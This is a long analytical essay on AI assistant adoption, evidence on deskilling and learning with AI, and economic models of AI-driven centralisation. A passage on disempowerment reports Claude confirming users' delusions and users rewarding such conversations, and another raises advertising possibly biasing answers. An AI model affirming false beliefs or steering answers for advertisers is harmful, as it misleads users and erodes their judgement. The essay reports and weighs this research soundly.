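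In May, Google itself counted 900 million Gemini users, 36 percent more than the estimate. Google and Meta also put their assistants into phones and apps that billions of people already had, so some of their monthly users may have tried the assistant only once. Adding the rows together would count many people more than once, because they use more than one assistant. OpenAI has the most users, but its share of the market had fallen below half by June, according to Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*.

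People also use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), six months after signing up, people were sending 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The rise in messages is more informative, because OpenAI counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so that number can only go up. Schneider fears that people come to rely on chatbots too gradually to notice what they are giving up, and in *The real long-term dangers of AI*, Bailey and Schneider call this a danger to the freedom to think. The rise in messages doesn't show whether this is happening, since someone who sends more of them may be checking the answers more carefully.

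The kinds of requests people make are better evidence of whether they hand decisions to chatbots. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarizes a large study of conversations that OpenAI and a Harvard economist published in 2025. Requests for guidance made up 28.3 percent, writing 28.1 percent and requests for information 21.3 percent. Guidance is the closest category to advice on a decision, but it includes a lot of tutoring, in which the user isn't handing over a choice.

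OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT to advertisers in stronger terms. In its section "Where decisions take shape", people choosing business software, planning a renovation or looking for a job explain their goals and limits, and ChatGPT helps them frame the decision, set criteria, compare alternatives and get closer to acting. This is a fair description of a decision layer, though OpenAI has advertising to sell. In the 2025 study, only about 2 percent of conversations were about products to buy.

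A person who asks an AI assistant for advice keeps the right to decide, but how much real authority she keeps depends on what she knows, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. An accountant who asks which accounting software to buy can reject a poor suggestion. A florist who has never used accounting software will probably choose from the three products the assistant names, and she won't notice that it left out a fourth.

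Advertisers would pay a lot to be among those three. By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT's advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, still only about a dollar per weekly user. The system chooses advertisements to fit the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, may also draw on the user's other activity in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from the answers, doesn't let them influence the answers and doesn't show advertisers anyone's private conversations.

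Heylighen had the same trouble with Google and Amazon in 2011, when he could not tell whether someone had paid for a high ranking. Outside researchers could check OpenAI's promise by asking the same model the same question a thousand times, half of them on accounts that show advertisements. If an advertiser's software appeared in 30 percent of the answers without advertisements and 45 percent of those with them, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A difference of two points could easily be chance, so detecting a small bias would take many more questions, even though it would affect many users.

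## 2023 to 2026: tests of whether relying on AI weakens human abilities

Before chatbots were common, Carr argued that people lose skills they stop practising, and Lanier argued that people lower their standards to suit a machine. Since 2023, researchers have tested similar claims on people who use AI at work and at school. Their papers often use the term cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task, such as remembering or reasoning, to a tool. Deskilling means losing an ability because a tool does the task instead.

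Most of the experiments concern people who are still learning a skill and may never acquire it if they rely on AI, such as a pupil who lets a chatbot do his fractions. This differs from losing a skill, as when a doctor gets worse at a job she has done for twenty years.

### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known study of lost skill is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI program that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795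 patients before and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be small.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience, so it is very unlikely that they forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the program and were less motivated and less focused without it.

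The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Either the doctors' skills had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but nobody had recorded why more than a third of the patients needed the examination.

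Much of the drop came from five women doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The fourteen men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could easily be due to chance. After an unusually good three months, a doctor's rate will often fall back towards normal with or without a new program.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' ability to detect adenomas without AI. They followed one centre for three years after it put AI in half its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 examinations of similar patients. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), both the strong and weak detectors among the 53 doctors did better with AI. Without it, the strong detectors kept improving and the weak ones stayed about the same. This is evidence against lasting deskilling, although the study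 covered only one centre, did not randomize patients and left out examinations by beginners.

All of these centres still did many examinations without AI, so neither study can show what happens to doctors who always have it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

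### Pupils who practise with a chatbot

In the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots in mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, they practised and then took an exam without AI. A control group had only the textbook and class notes. A second group also had a plain chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third had the same model instructed to give hints and withhold answers.

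The first version of the paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that, in practice, pupils using the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the control group and those using the tutor scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot's users scored 17 percent lower than the control group. The tutor's users scored about the same as the control group, so almost none of their gain in practice carried over.

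The study is strong evidence that pupils can score well in practice but learn poorly, because the researchers randomly chose which classes got which tool. It is weaker evidence of long-term harm, because each exam came straight after the practice. GPT-4 also answered only about half of the problems correctly, so some pupils may have learned from wrong solutions. A more accurate model would remove that problem but make copying more tempting.

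Some economists have followed pupils for much longer, though without a randomized trial. 极客公园's *越会用AI的人，学习能力退化得越快* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a study of 26,811 pupils at nine schools in one county in central China between September 2022 and June 2025. Pupils who used AI got 18 percent higher marks for homework and finished it in 45 minutes rather than 64. In closed-book exams, they scored 20 percent lower than pupils who did not use it. The gap was 27 percent in social studies and 9 percent in Chinese.

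The article reports an exam loss of 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the year group to below about 92 percent of it. But pupils chose whether to use AI, and those who were already losing interest in school may have been the quickest to start. The exam results come from school records, but the data on who used AI come from questionnaires.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares types of question using ten years of data from an online mathematics tutor, covering 3.2 million interactions. Word problems are easy to hand to a chatbot, and after ChatGPT's release students finished them faster when unsupervised but not when supervised. They also remembered less of the material in later supervised tests. A general decline, for example after the pandemic, should have affected other kinds of problem too. But the data doesn't show which students used AI,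 and word problems also require careful reading, which might have declined for other reasons.

### Programmers and consultants

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. They randomly chose who could also use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17 percent difference (4.15/27 is about 15 percent). The AI group also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

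The gap was widest on finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical AI user had run into one. Difficulty finding errors is a serious weakness in someone whose job is to check AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
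|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

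The table suggests that AI does little harm to people who use it to understand the work. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious, and would then have learned more anyway. The experiment lasted only about an hour, and participants didn't need to know Trio the next day. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the result goes against his employer's commercial interest.

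Trials like this are getting harder to run. In a pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers moved to another platform and checked the recordings.

For experienced workers, the question may be whether AI teaches them anything new. *The skill was in the tool, not the person* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 487 management consultants, some of whom got ChatGPT and training for data science tasks outside their expertise. Those consultants beat the control group on all three tasks but showed no sign of having learned data science when tested later without ChatGPT. They lost nothing, and their firm got better work for as long as it paid for the tool, but a manager could wrongly promote one of them to check other people's data science.

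### Trials in which people learned more

Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, with or without ordinary AI tools. On a later test without AI, the students who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61 percent of the others. The advantage was still there a week later. Using AI had little effect on the quality of the essays.

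Contractor and Reyes also collected earlier trials that ended with a test taken without AI. In one, students with unrestricted AI tutoring scored 0.34 standard deviations higher in an exam with prizes for good results. Restricted access raised scores by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The Turkish trial would lead one to expect the opposite. In another trial, 275 programming students used ChatGPT, a specialized tutor or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither learned more than the group without AI.

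One possible explanation is the task. A pupil who copies the solution to an equation doesn't practise the skill the exam will test, whereas a student who asks what caused a war and reads the answer has studied for a test on the war. Motivation probably matters too, because someone with money at stake in an exam has a reason to ask for explanations. No trial has yet varied the task, the motivation and the tool together, so this remains a guess.

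AI can also pass on good habits. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites a field study in which inexperienced employees seemed to keep what they had learned with AI. In research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond on customer support, the software suggested replies based on those of the best agents. When it broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before using it. The suggestions had shown them examples of good work, which they then had to apply with real customers.

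Reviews that combine many studies find a small average benefit to learning, with wide variation. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which draws on 1,840 results from 67 earlier reviews, found strong signs that researchers had published favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. Correcting for this cut the average benefit to about 0.2 standard deviations, a third of the uncorrected figure. A new study's result would probably fall anywhere from a loss of 1.5 standard deviations to a gain of 1.9, so the average is almost useless to a school choosing a particular tool.

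For programming alone, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found a benefit of 0.14 across ten studies, too small to distinguish from zero. In some of these studies, students could use AI during the test, so their scores measure how well they work with AI and are weak evidence of what they learned.

### Effort, memory and giving up

A tool may weaken people's abilities by making them think less hard. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity at one electrode follows activity at another. Its members also had trouble quoting their own essays and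 felt less ownership of them. In a fourth session, 18 people swapped conditions. Former ChatGPT users who wrote without a tool still had reduced connectivity in some frequency bands.

The study became famous, but its evidence is weak. In a published *Comment on* the study (2026), Stanković, Hirche and colleagues estimate that it needed about 159 people. They also point out that the researchers may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests and did not clearly explain how they allowed for this. If ChatGPT had no effect, 1,000 tests at the usual threshold would still produce about 50 "significant" results. The study's results and discussion sections also contradict each other on one comparison of how well people could quote.

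Weaker connectivity might also reflect lower motivation or a different way of working. The trouble with quoting is easier to explain, because people seldom remember sentences they did not write. Stanković and colleagues add that the search engine group quoted as accurately as the group without tools. So relying on a tool does not always weaken memory.

*ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (Georgiou, 2025) reports a simpler experiment in which students were randomly assigned to write an argument with or without ChatGPT and then rated their own effort and attention. The ChatGPT group gave lower ratings. Most tools are meant to save effort, so the finding is worrying only if people also try less hard when they later work without the tool.

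Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether relying on AI weakens people's ability to work without it. In their first experiment, people in the United States worked through twelve fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that knew the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. The AI group solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

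Part of this difference came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People who could not do fractions failed this check in the control group but could pass it with AI, so more of them stayed in the AI group. A second, larger experiment tested everyone before the AI was available. In that experiment, the gap in correct answers was 6 percentage points instead of 17, and the difference in skipping, 10 percent against 7, could be due to chance.

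The people who had asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. As with the programmers, people chose how to use the AI, although the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

The AI users had missed some practice, and they may also have resented having to work again for the same flat fee. Fifteen minutes is too short a time for them to have forgotten fractions. Liu and colleagues think AI leads people to expect immediate answers. Testing people again the next day could show whether this expectation lasts.

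### Deference to the machine's advice

To test how far people follow wrong advice, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the supposed AI rating was correct, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82 to 46 percent. The researchers had supplied wrong ratings for 12 of the 40 scans, far more than a hospital would tolerate, but had not told the radiologists to expect so many.

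The largest source on deference to AI in everyday life is Anthropic's record of conversations with Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to analyse 1.5 million of these conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. For example, someone who asks Claude to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest could end up signing a text that doesn't express her view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less able to act on her values.

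A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. The most common severe form was the potential to distort a person's view of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Signs that people had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048 percent. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

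Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software, the largest category. People evidently hand over some personal decisions, but mostly technical work.

These rates depend on an AI model's judgement. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of its ratings came within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This is a lenient test, because a rater who called every conversation mild would come within one level on all but the severe ones. The true rates could also be higher, since someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so.

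Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to others. Training a model to earn good ratings might therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. Among rated conversations, such conversations also became more common during 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed too.

### Variety

AI can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found this effect when nearly 300 people wrote very short stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, others for up to five, and the rest had no help. Readers rated stories by writers offered up to five ideas about 8 percent more novel than those written without AI, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI were about a tenth more similar to one another.

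The stories were only eight sentences long, and all the ideas came from one model, which is now several generations old. Later experiments have mostly found the same effect in other settings. *PAUSE* (2026) cites one in which novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used an image search or no aid, and often copied details from the AI's pictures. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) gave people in India and the United States AI writing suggestions, which made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'.

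Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) found the opposite. More than 800 people from over 40 countries read examples of new uses for everyday objects, then thought of their own. When many of the examples came from AI, the group's ideas became more varied but no better. The results may differ because these people read AI ideas among other people's and then had to come up with one of their own, while Doshi and Hauser's writers could build directly on what the AI gave them.

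An AI system can therefore increase the variety of people's ideas if it gives different people different suggestions, but a single assistant that gives everyone its best suggestion will tend to reduce it. Switching to another company's assistant would help only if its suggestions differed from the first assistant's.

### What experts expect by 2035

In April 2025, Elon University in North Carolina published a survey of about 300 experts on how AI will have changed people by 2035. The university had invited technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and others it considered knowledgeable, so the respondents were not a random sample of any profession. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply.

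Sixty-one percent of the experts surveyed expected at least deep and meaningful change. Half thought the change would be equally for better and worse, 23 percent mostly for worse and 16 percent mostly for better. For nine of the twelve human traits in the survey, including empathy and the willingness to think deeply, more experts expected harm than benefit. The three exceptions were creativity, decision-making, and curiosity and the capacity to learn.

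These answers are opinions about the future. They are interesting mainly because the three hopeful exceptions are close to what the experiments measure, and the experimental results in those areas are mixed.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

The experiments test individuals, but people also learn from what others have found out. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) built a model in which good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. One is general and belongs to everybody, such as how a disease usually develops. The other is about a particular case, such as how one patient is doing. The model works as follows:

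1. People who make an effort to understand their own case also discover a little general knowledge, which others can use.
2. They ignore this benefit to others when they decide how much effort to make.
3. AI gives them good advice about their own case, so they make less effort and add less to the shared stock.
4. A smaller stock makes effort less rewarding, so people reduce it further.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how shared knowledge could collapse. Suppose a society has 100 units of it, and a fifth goes out of date each year. People add 20 units a year, or 40 percent of the stock if that is less, because it is hard to discover anything when little is known. This keeps the stock at 100. If AI reduces what people add by 40 percent, the stock gradually falls to 60 and stays there. If AI reduces it by 60 percent, people can never replace everything that goes out of date.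 The stock halves in about eight years and eventually disappears, although everyone still gets good personal advice for much of that time.

In the model, more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, because it improves their immediate decisions but gives them more reason to stop finding things out. Collapse occurs only if the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. Better ways of pooling what people discover always help.

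*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) accepts that the danger is real but makes five criticisms. The model divides knowledge into fixed types and assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Nobody has measured how strongly people reduce their effort, which determines whether there is a collapse. Similar alarms about earlier technologies proved exaggerated, and no government is likely to adopt the proposed remedy of making AI less accurate.

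The assumption about AI matters most. If AI systems make discoveries and publish them in a usable form, the public stock of knowledge could grow even while people make less effort. If a company keeps its system's discoveries to itself, that stock could still shrink, and the company would gain the informational advantage that the central-system scenario describes.

The main evidence for the model is that public posts on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25 percent after ChatGPT appeared. When someone asks a chatbot in private instead, other people can't find the answer later. But many of the missing questions may have been repeats that would have added nothing to shared knowledge.

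### From a few hours to a whole society

In most of these studies, people do better while they have AI, but their performance with it does not reliably show what they can do alone. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) therefore recommends that teachers assess how students reach an answer as well as the answer itself. When people later work without AI, their results range from clearly worse to clearly better. Harm is most common where the tool does what people are supposed to practise.

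The design of the tool can prevent some of this. *Is AI making us dumber?* (Rosen, 2026) reports that tools that guide people may help them keep their skills. The Turkish trial is the best evidence because it randomly assigned pupils to a plain chatbot or a tutor. But the trial in which unrestricted tutoring worked better shows that withholding answers is not always best. Users may also prefer the tool that does the work for them, as they seem to prefer conversations in which Claude takes over their judgement.

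None of this shows that humanity is losing its abilities. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why existing methods cannot settle the question. Trials can measure learning, but only in small groups. Companies' usage data covers millions of people but doesn't show what they could do without AI. Giving a random sample of adults regular exams without AI for years would fill part of the gap.

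A society could still be able to correct its machines even if average ability clearly declined. Few people have ever been able to read a colonoscopy, and patients are safe as long as enough doctors can. The Polish doctors learned this skill decades before they had AI. The studies have not yet tested their successors, who may never work without AI.

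## 2023 to 2026: whether AI makes central decision-making efficient

Even if people kept all their abilities, a society might hand its decisions to a central system that decided better than they did. Hayek thought a central system could not decide better, because too much of the necessary knowledge is local. Harari suggested in 2018 that AI might remove this obstacle for governments, and economists have since asked whether it does so for companies and whole economies.

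In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the most detailed argument that AI makes central decision-making efficient. They assume AI that can do all the cognitive work people can, and ask who should own a business's assets once it exists.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in the same chain. They first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts effort into the business. A manager might learn what people in her neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they bargain over the earnings.

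No contract can specify this effort, because no court could check how well a manager has got to know her customers. She therefore works only as hard as her likely share of the earnings makes worthwhile. Because others get part of the benefit, she tends to do too little, as does headquarters.

A manager who owns her café can bargain for more, because she could carry on alone. To work out the shares, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suppose that the three parties join the business in a random order and that each receives the average of what its arrival adds across the six possible orders. In three of these orders, a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone, because the managers cannot team up without headquarters. In one, she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. In the other two, she arrives last.

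Suppose a little extra effort adds a value of *v* when a manager works with headquarters and only her own café is available. Two numbers then decide who should own the cafés:

- λ is the coordination gain. If headquarters owns both cafés, the same effort adds λ*v*, because headquarters can fit the plans of the two together. λ is at least 1.
- α is the manager's local autonomy. If she owns her café and works alone, the effort adds α*v*. α lies between 0 and 1.

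If headquarters owns the cafés, the manager's reward for the extra effort is λ*v*/6, since she has nothing to work with on her own. If she owns her café, it is *v*/6 + α*v*/2. (She also gets a share of what all three earn together, but this is the same whoever owns the cafés.) Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership if

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. If the condition holds, everyone works harder under central ownership and the business earns more in total. Even if the condition fails, the business can still earn more under central ownership if headquarters' own effort is valuable enough.

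For example, if *v* is $12 and α is 0.2, a manager who owns her café gets $3.20 for the extra effort. A manager who doesn't own her café gets $4 if λ is 2, but only $3 if λ is 1.5. She gets more than the owner only if λ is above 1.6. If α is zero, any coordination gain is enough for her to get more.

### When local knowledge can move

The result is different if a café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, it cannot run one while working with the manager of the other, so it has nothing to coordinate. λ drops out of the manager's reward, which falls to $2. Headquarters gains nothing from ownership either, because it can't run any café alone. The managers should then own the cafés, however valuable coordination might have been, which extends Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot to the question of ownership.

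Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes such knowledge transferable. It can read old paper records, learn tacit knowledge from recordings of skilled people at work, and find patterns nobody knew about, such as signs of fraud. Headquarters can then take over a manager's knowledge along with her café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

AI therefore reverses the result only where coordination is valuable enough. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) made this clearer in slides for a talk about the chapter, using a simpler model with a single local entrepreneur. Once knowledge can move, either side may be the better owner, depending on how much each side's effort adds.

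### Ten cafés and limited attention

Headquarters might have all the managers' knowledge and still be unable to use it, because people can read and think about only so much at once. Suppose there are *N* managers and headquarters can process the information from only *K* of their cafés. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is better if

λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés, λ has to exceed the following values:

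| Cafés that headquarters can process | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.61 |

If α is 0.2 and headquarters can process only two cafés, coordination has to make a manager's effort more than six times as valuable. If headquarters can process all ten, coordination has to make that effort only about a quarter more valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise this capacity, *K*, because models can already take in hundreds of pages or more at once and search much larger collections for relevant facts. A central office also simplifies communication, since ten managers who all deal directly with one another have 45 relationships to maintain, while a headquarters has ten.

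The figure of 6.2 exaggerates the obstacle, though, because the formula compares owning all ten cafés with owning none. A café that headquarters owns but can't process adds nothing to its bargain with the manager, so a sensible headquarters that could process two cafés would buy only two. In the slides, assets move to the centre gradually as *K* grows. Centralization is therefore likely to come in steps, some of which may need only a small increase in *K*.

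### What the model leaves out

The formula uses the same λ whether headquarters coordinates two cafés or ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this assumption "quite strong". Two cafés on the same street might gain a lot from planning their menus together, while a third in another city adds little. The chapter also gives no measured values for λ or α, so readers can't use the formulas to determine whether a real company has passed the threshold.

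A more serious problem is that the model assumes the benefits of a manager's effort leave with her if she quits, which gives her bargaining power even when headquarters owns everything. But if AI records each lesson as she learns it, headquarters can keep the lessons and replace her. She then has less reason to learn anything new, and central ownership is less attractive than the formula suggests. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralization may weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills, but the condition for central ownership doesn't include this cost.

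The model counts only what the managers and headquarters earn. It leaves out customers who pay more for coffee because the chain has bought its rivals, and people who want to know why headquarters closed their local café. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the owner at the start, whereas in many versions of the central-system scenario somebody takes control without consent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that efficiency is not the only concern. They think the political danger depends less on centralization itself than on whether those with power are accountable.

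### Cookies, Walmart and the size of shops

The chapter's evidence comes mainly from retail, and its clearest example is from the 1980s. Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops, used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the company had "removed the decision-making process from the store level".

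Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987. By 1991 its system automatically generated each shop's orders and shared sales data with suppliers. Central managers decided which products each shop would stock and in what quantities. Hayek used spare stock as an example of local knowledge in his argument, but a sales system can report spare stock to headquarters within seconds, provided that it hasn't been stolen or put on the wrong shelf.

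Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. Other studies they cite found that companies investing heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, and that large software investments predict later gains in market share.

Most of this happened before modern AI, so it is evidence about satellites, databases and ordinary software. Market share is also a poor measure of who makes the decisions, since a chain with a thousand shops may let each manager choose the stock. And retailers grow for other reasons, such as cheap credit or bulk discounts. Mrs. Fields and Walmart do show decisions moving to headquarters, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig chose these two companies because they fit their argument.

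The chapter says that past trends are "not necessarily predictive" of what more powerful AI will do. Its one example of an AI running a business is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a 2025 model managed a small shop, made some very bad choices and failed to make a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recommend testing whether companies centralise more of their decisions after adopting AI. Such a study would be much better evidence, especially if it recorded who made particular decisions before and after the adoption.

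### Reasons to keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could work against centralization. One is that AI systems learn common patterns from large amounts of data but can fail in rare cases. A café manager may know what to do when the river floods her street, which happens once in ten years and nowhere else in the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the manager's advantage to shrink as AI learns more from fewer examples.

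Communication delay is a more permanent limit on centralization. A signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make some decisions alone, and a drone in combat may have only milliseconds to react. But headquarters can still choose the rover's route and write the software that steers it. Most businesses can wait a second for an answer, so delay still allows far more centralization than exists today.

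Laws and public preferences could keep decisions local even where central ones are more efficient. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy laws can keep databases apart, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. People may also want a human judge to sentence them, however good the software is. These limits last only as long as voters and legislators support them. They may also keep a person in the job but leave her little real authority.

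In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published response to the chapter, the economist Goldfarb argues that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. In a café franchise, the local routines are often already in a manual, while headquarters has the hard-to-copy skills in marketing and supply. If AI gives the café manager those skills, she may not need headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this possibility but expect coordination to matter more where decisions depend heavily on one another.

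In their formula, Goldfarb's manager has a higher α. Suppose there are ten cafés, headquarters can process them all, and λ is 1.5. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.24, so central ownership wins. If AI also raises α to 0.5, the threshold rises to 1.61, and the condition no longer guarantees that result. Showing that AI makes headquarters more capable is therefore not enough, because the outcome also depends on how much AI helps the managers.

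Goldfarb points to sellers on Amazon and Shopify, who use the platforms' tools for payments and delivery but run their own businesses. He expects AI to spread quickly, as phones and the internet did, especially if several companies offer competing models. But a platform still records every sale made on it, so much of the information stays in one place even though decisions such as pricing are spread among thousands of sellers.

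Both sides cite Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with only one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see it as a sign of centralization, because one person would make decisions that thousands of people used to make. Goldfarb replies that such people could compete with large corporations. A thousand one-person companies might well be less centralized than ten large ones, unless they all followed the same AI model's advice.

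### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The model assumes that local knowledge already exists and that AI can copy it. Davidson (2024) objects in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that much economic knowledge arises only when people act in a market. At an auction, for example, a bidder may not know how much she would pay for a painting until she sees who else wants it. Past sales can suggest a price, but nobody can collect her final bid beforehand because she hasn't decided on it yet.

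Davidson applies this to companies too. A carmaker can plan its production because outside markets set prices for steel and aluminium. If one company owned every mine, mill and factory, it would have no such prices. This is a serious objection to running a whole economy as one company, but much less of an obstacle to a few enormous companies that still trade with one another.

Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. He accepts that AI can improve planning inside companies and governments, but he thinks this works best when they operate within a competitive market. A simulated price differs from a market price because nobody makes a profit or a loss on it. He also warns that people will manipulate whatever a planner measures. If the planner rewards clinics for short waiting lists, some will stop adding patients.

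Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* uses the Sony Walkman as an example. Sony's surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder, Akio Morita, launched one in 1979 against the objections of the rest of the company. More data about what people said they wanted would not have helped, because many of them wanted a Walkman only after it existed.

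But Morita led Sony and overruled the people below him, so the story supports having many independent companies more than it supports leaving decisions to local managers. If each of twenty companies has a 5 percent chance of backing a strange idea, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 64 percent. A single planner with the same taste would have a 5 percent chance of backing it. The planner could pay for twenty experiments at once, but it would still have to approve them.

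A reader commented under the essay that its arguments rule out a totally planned economy but not one far more centralized than today's. That is fair, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim only the latter. The objection about undiscovered knowledge is strongest for new products and weakest for routine decisions, such as how much milk to send to each café.

Acemoglu (2023) considered AI-enabled planning two years before the chapter appeared. He called it "a very big if" whether AI could do all the calculation and data collection that markets do, and he too thought that it could not replace the creation of new information. His main worry was power. Stalin had enough information, and the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s happened because he used it to take as much grain as possible, not because he miscalculated. A more efficient planner with the same aims would have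 done more harm.

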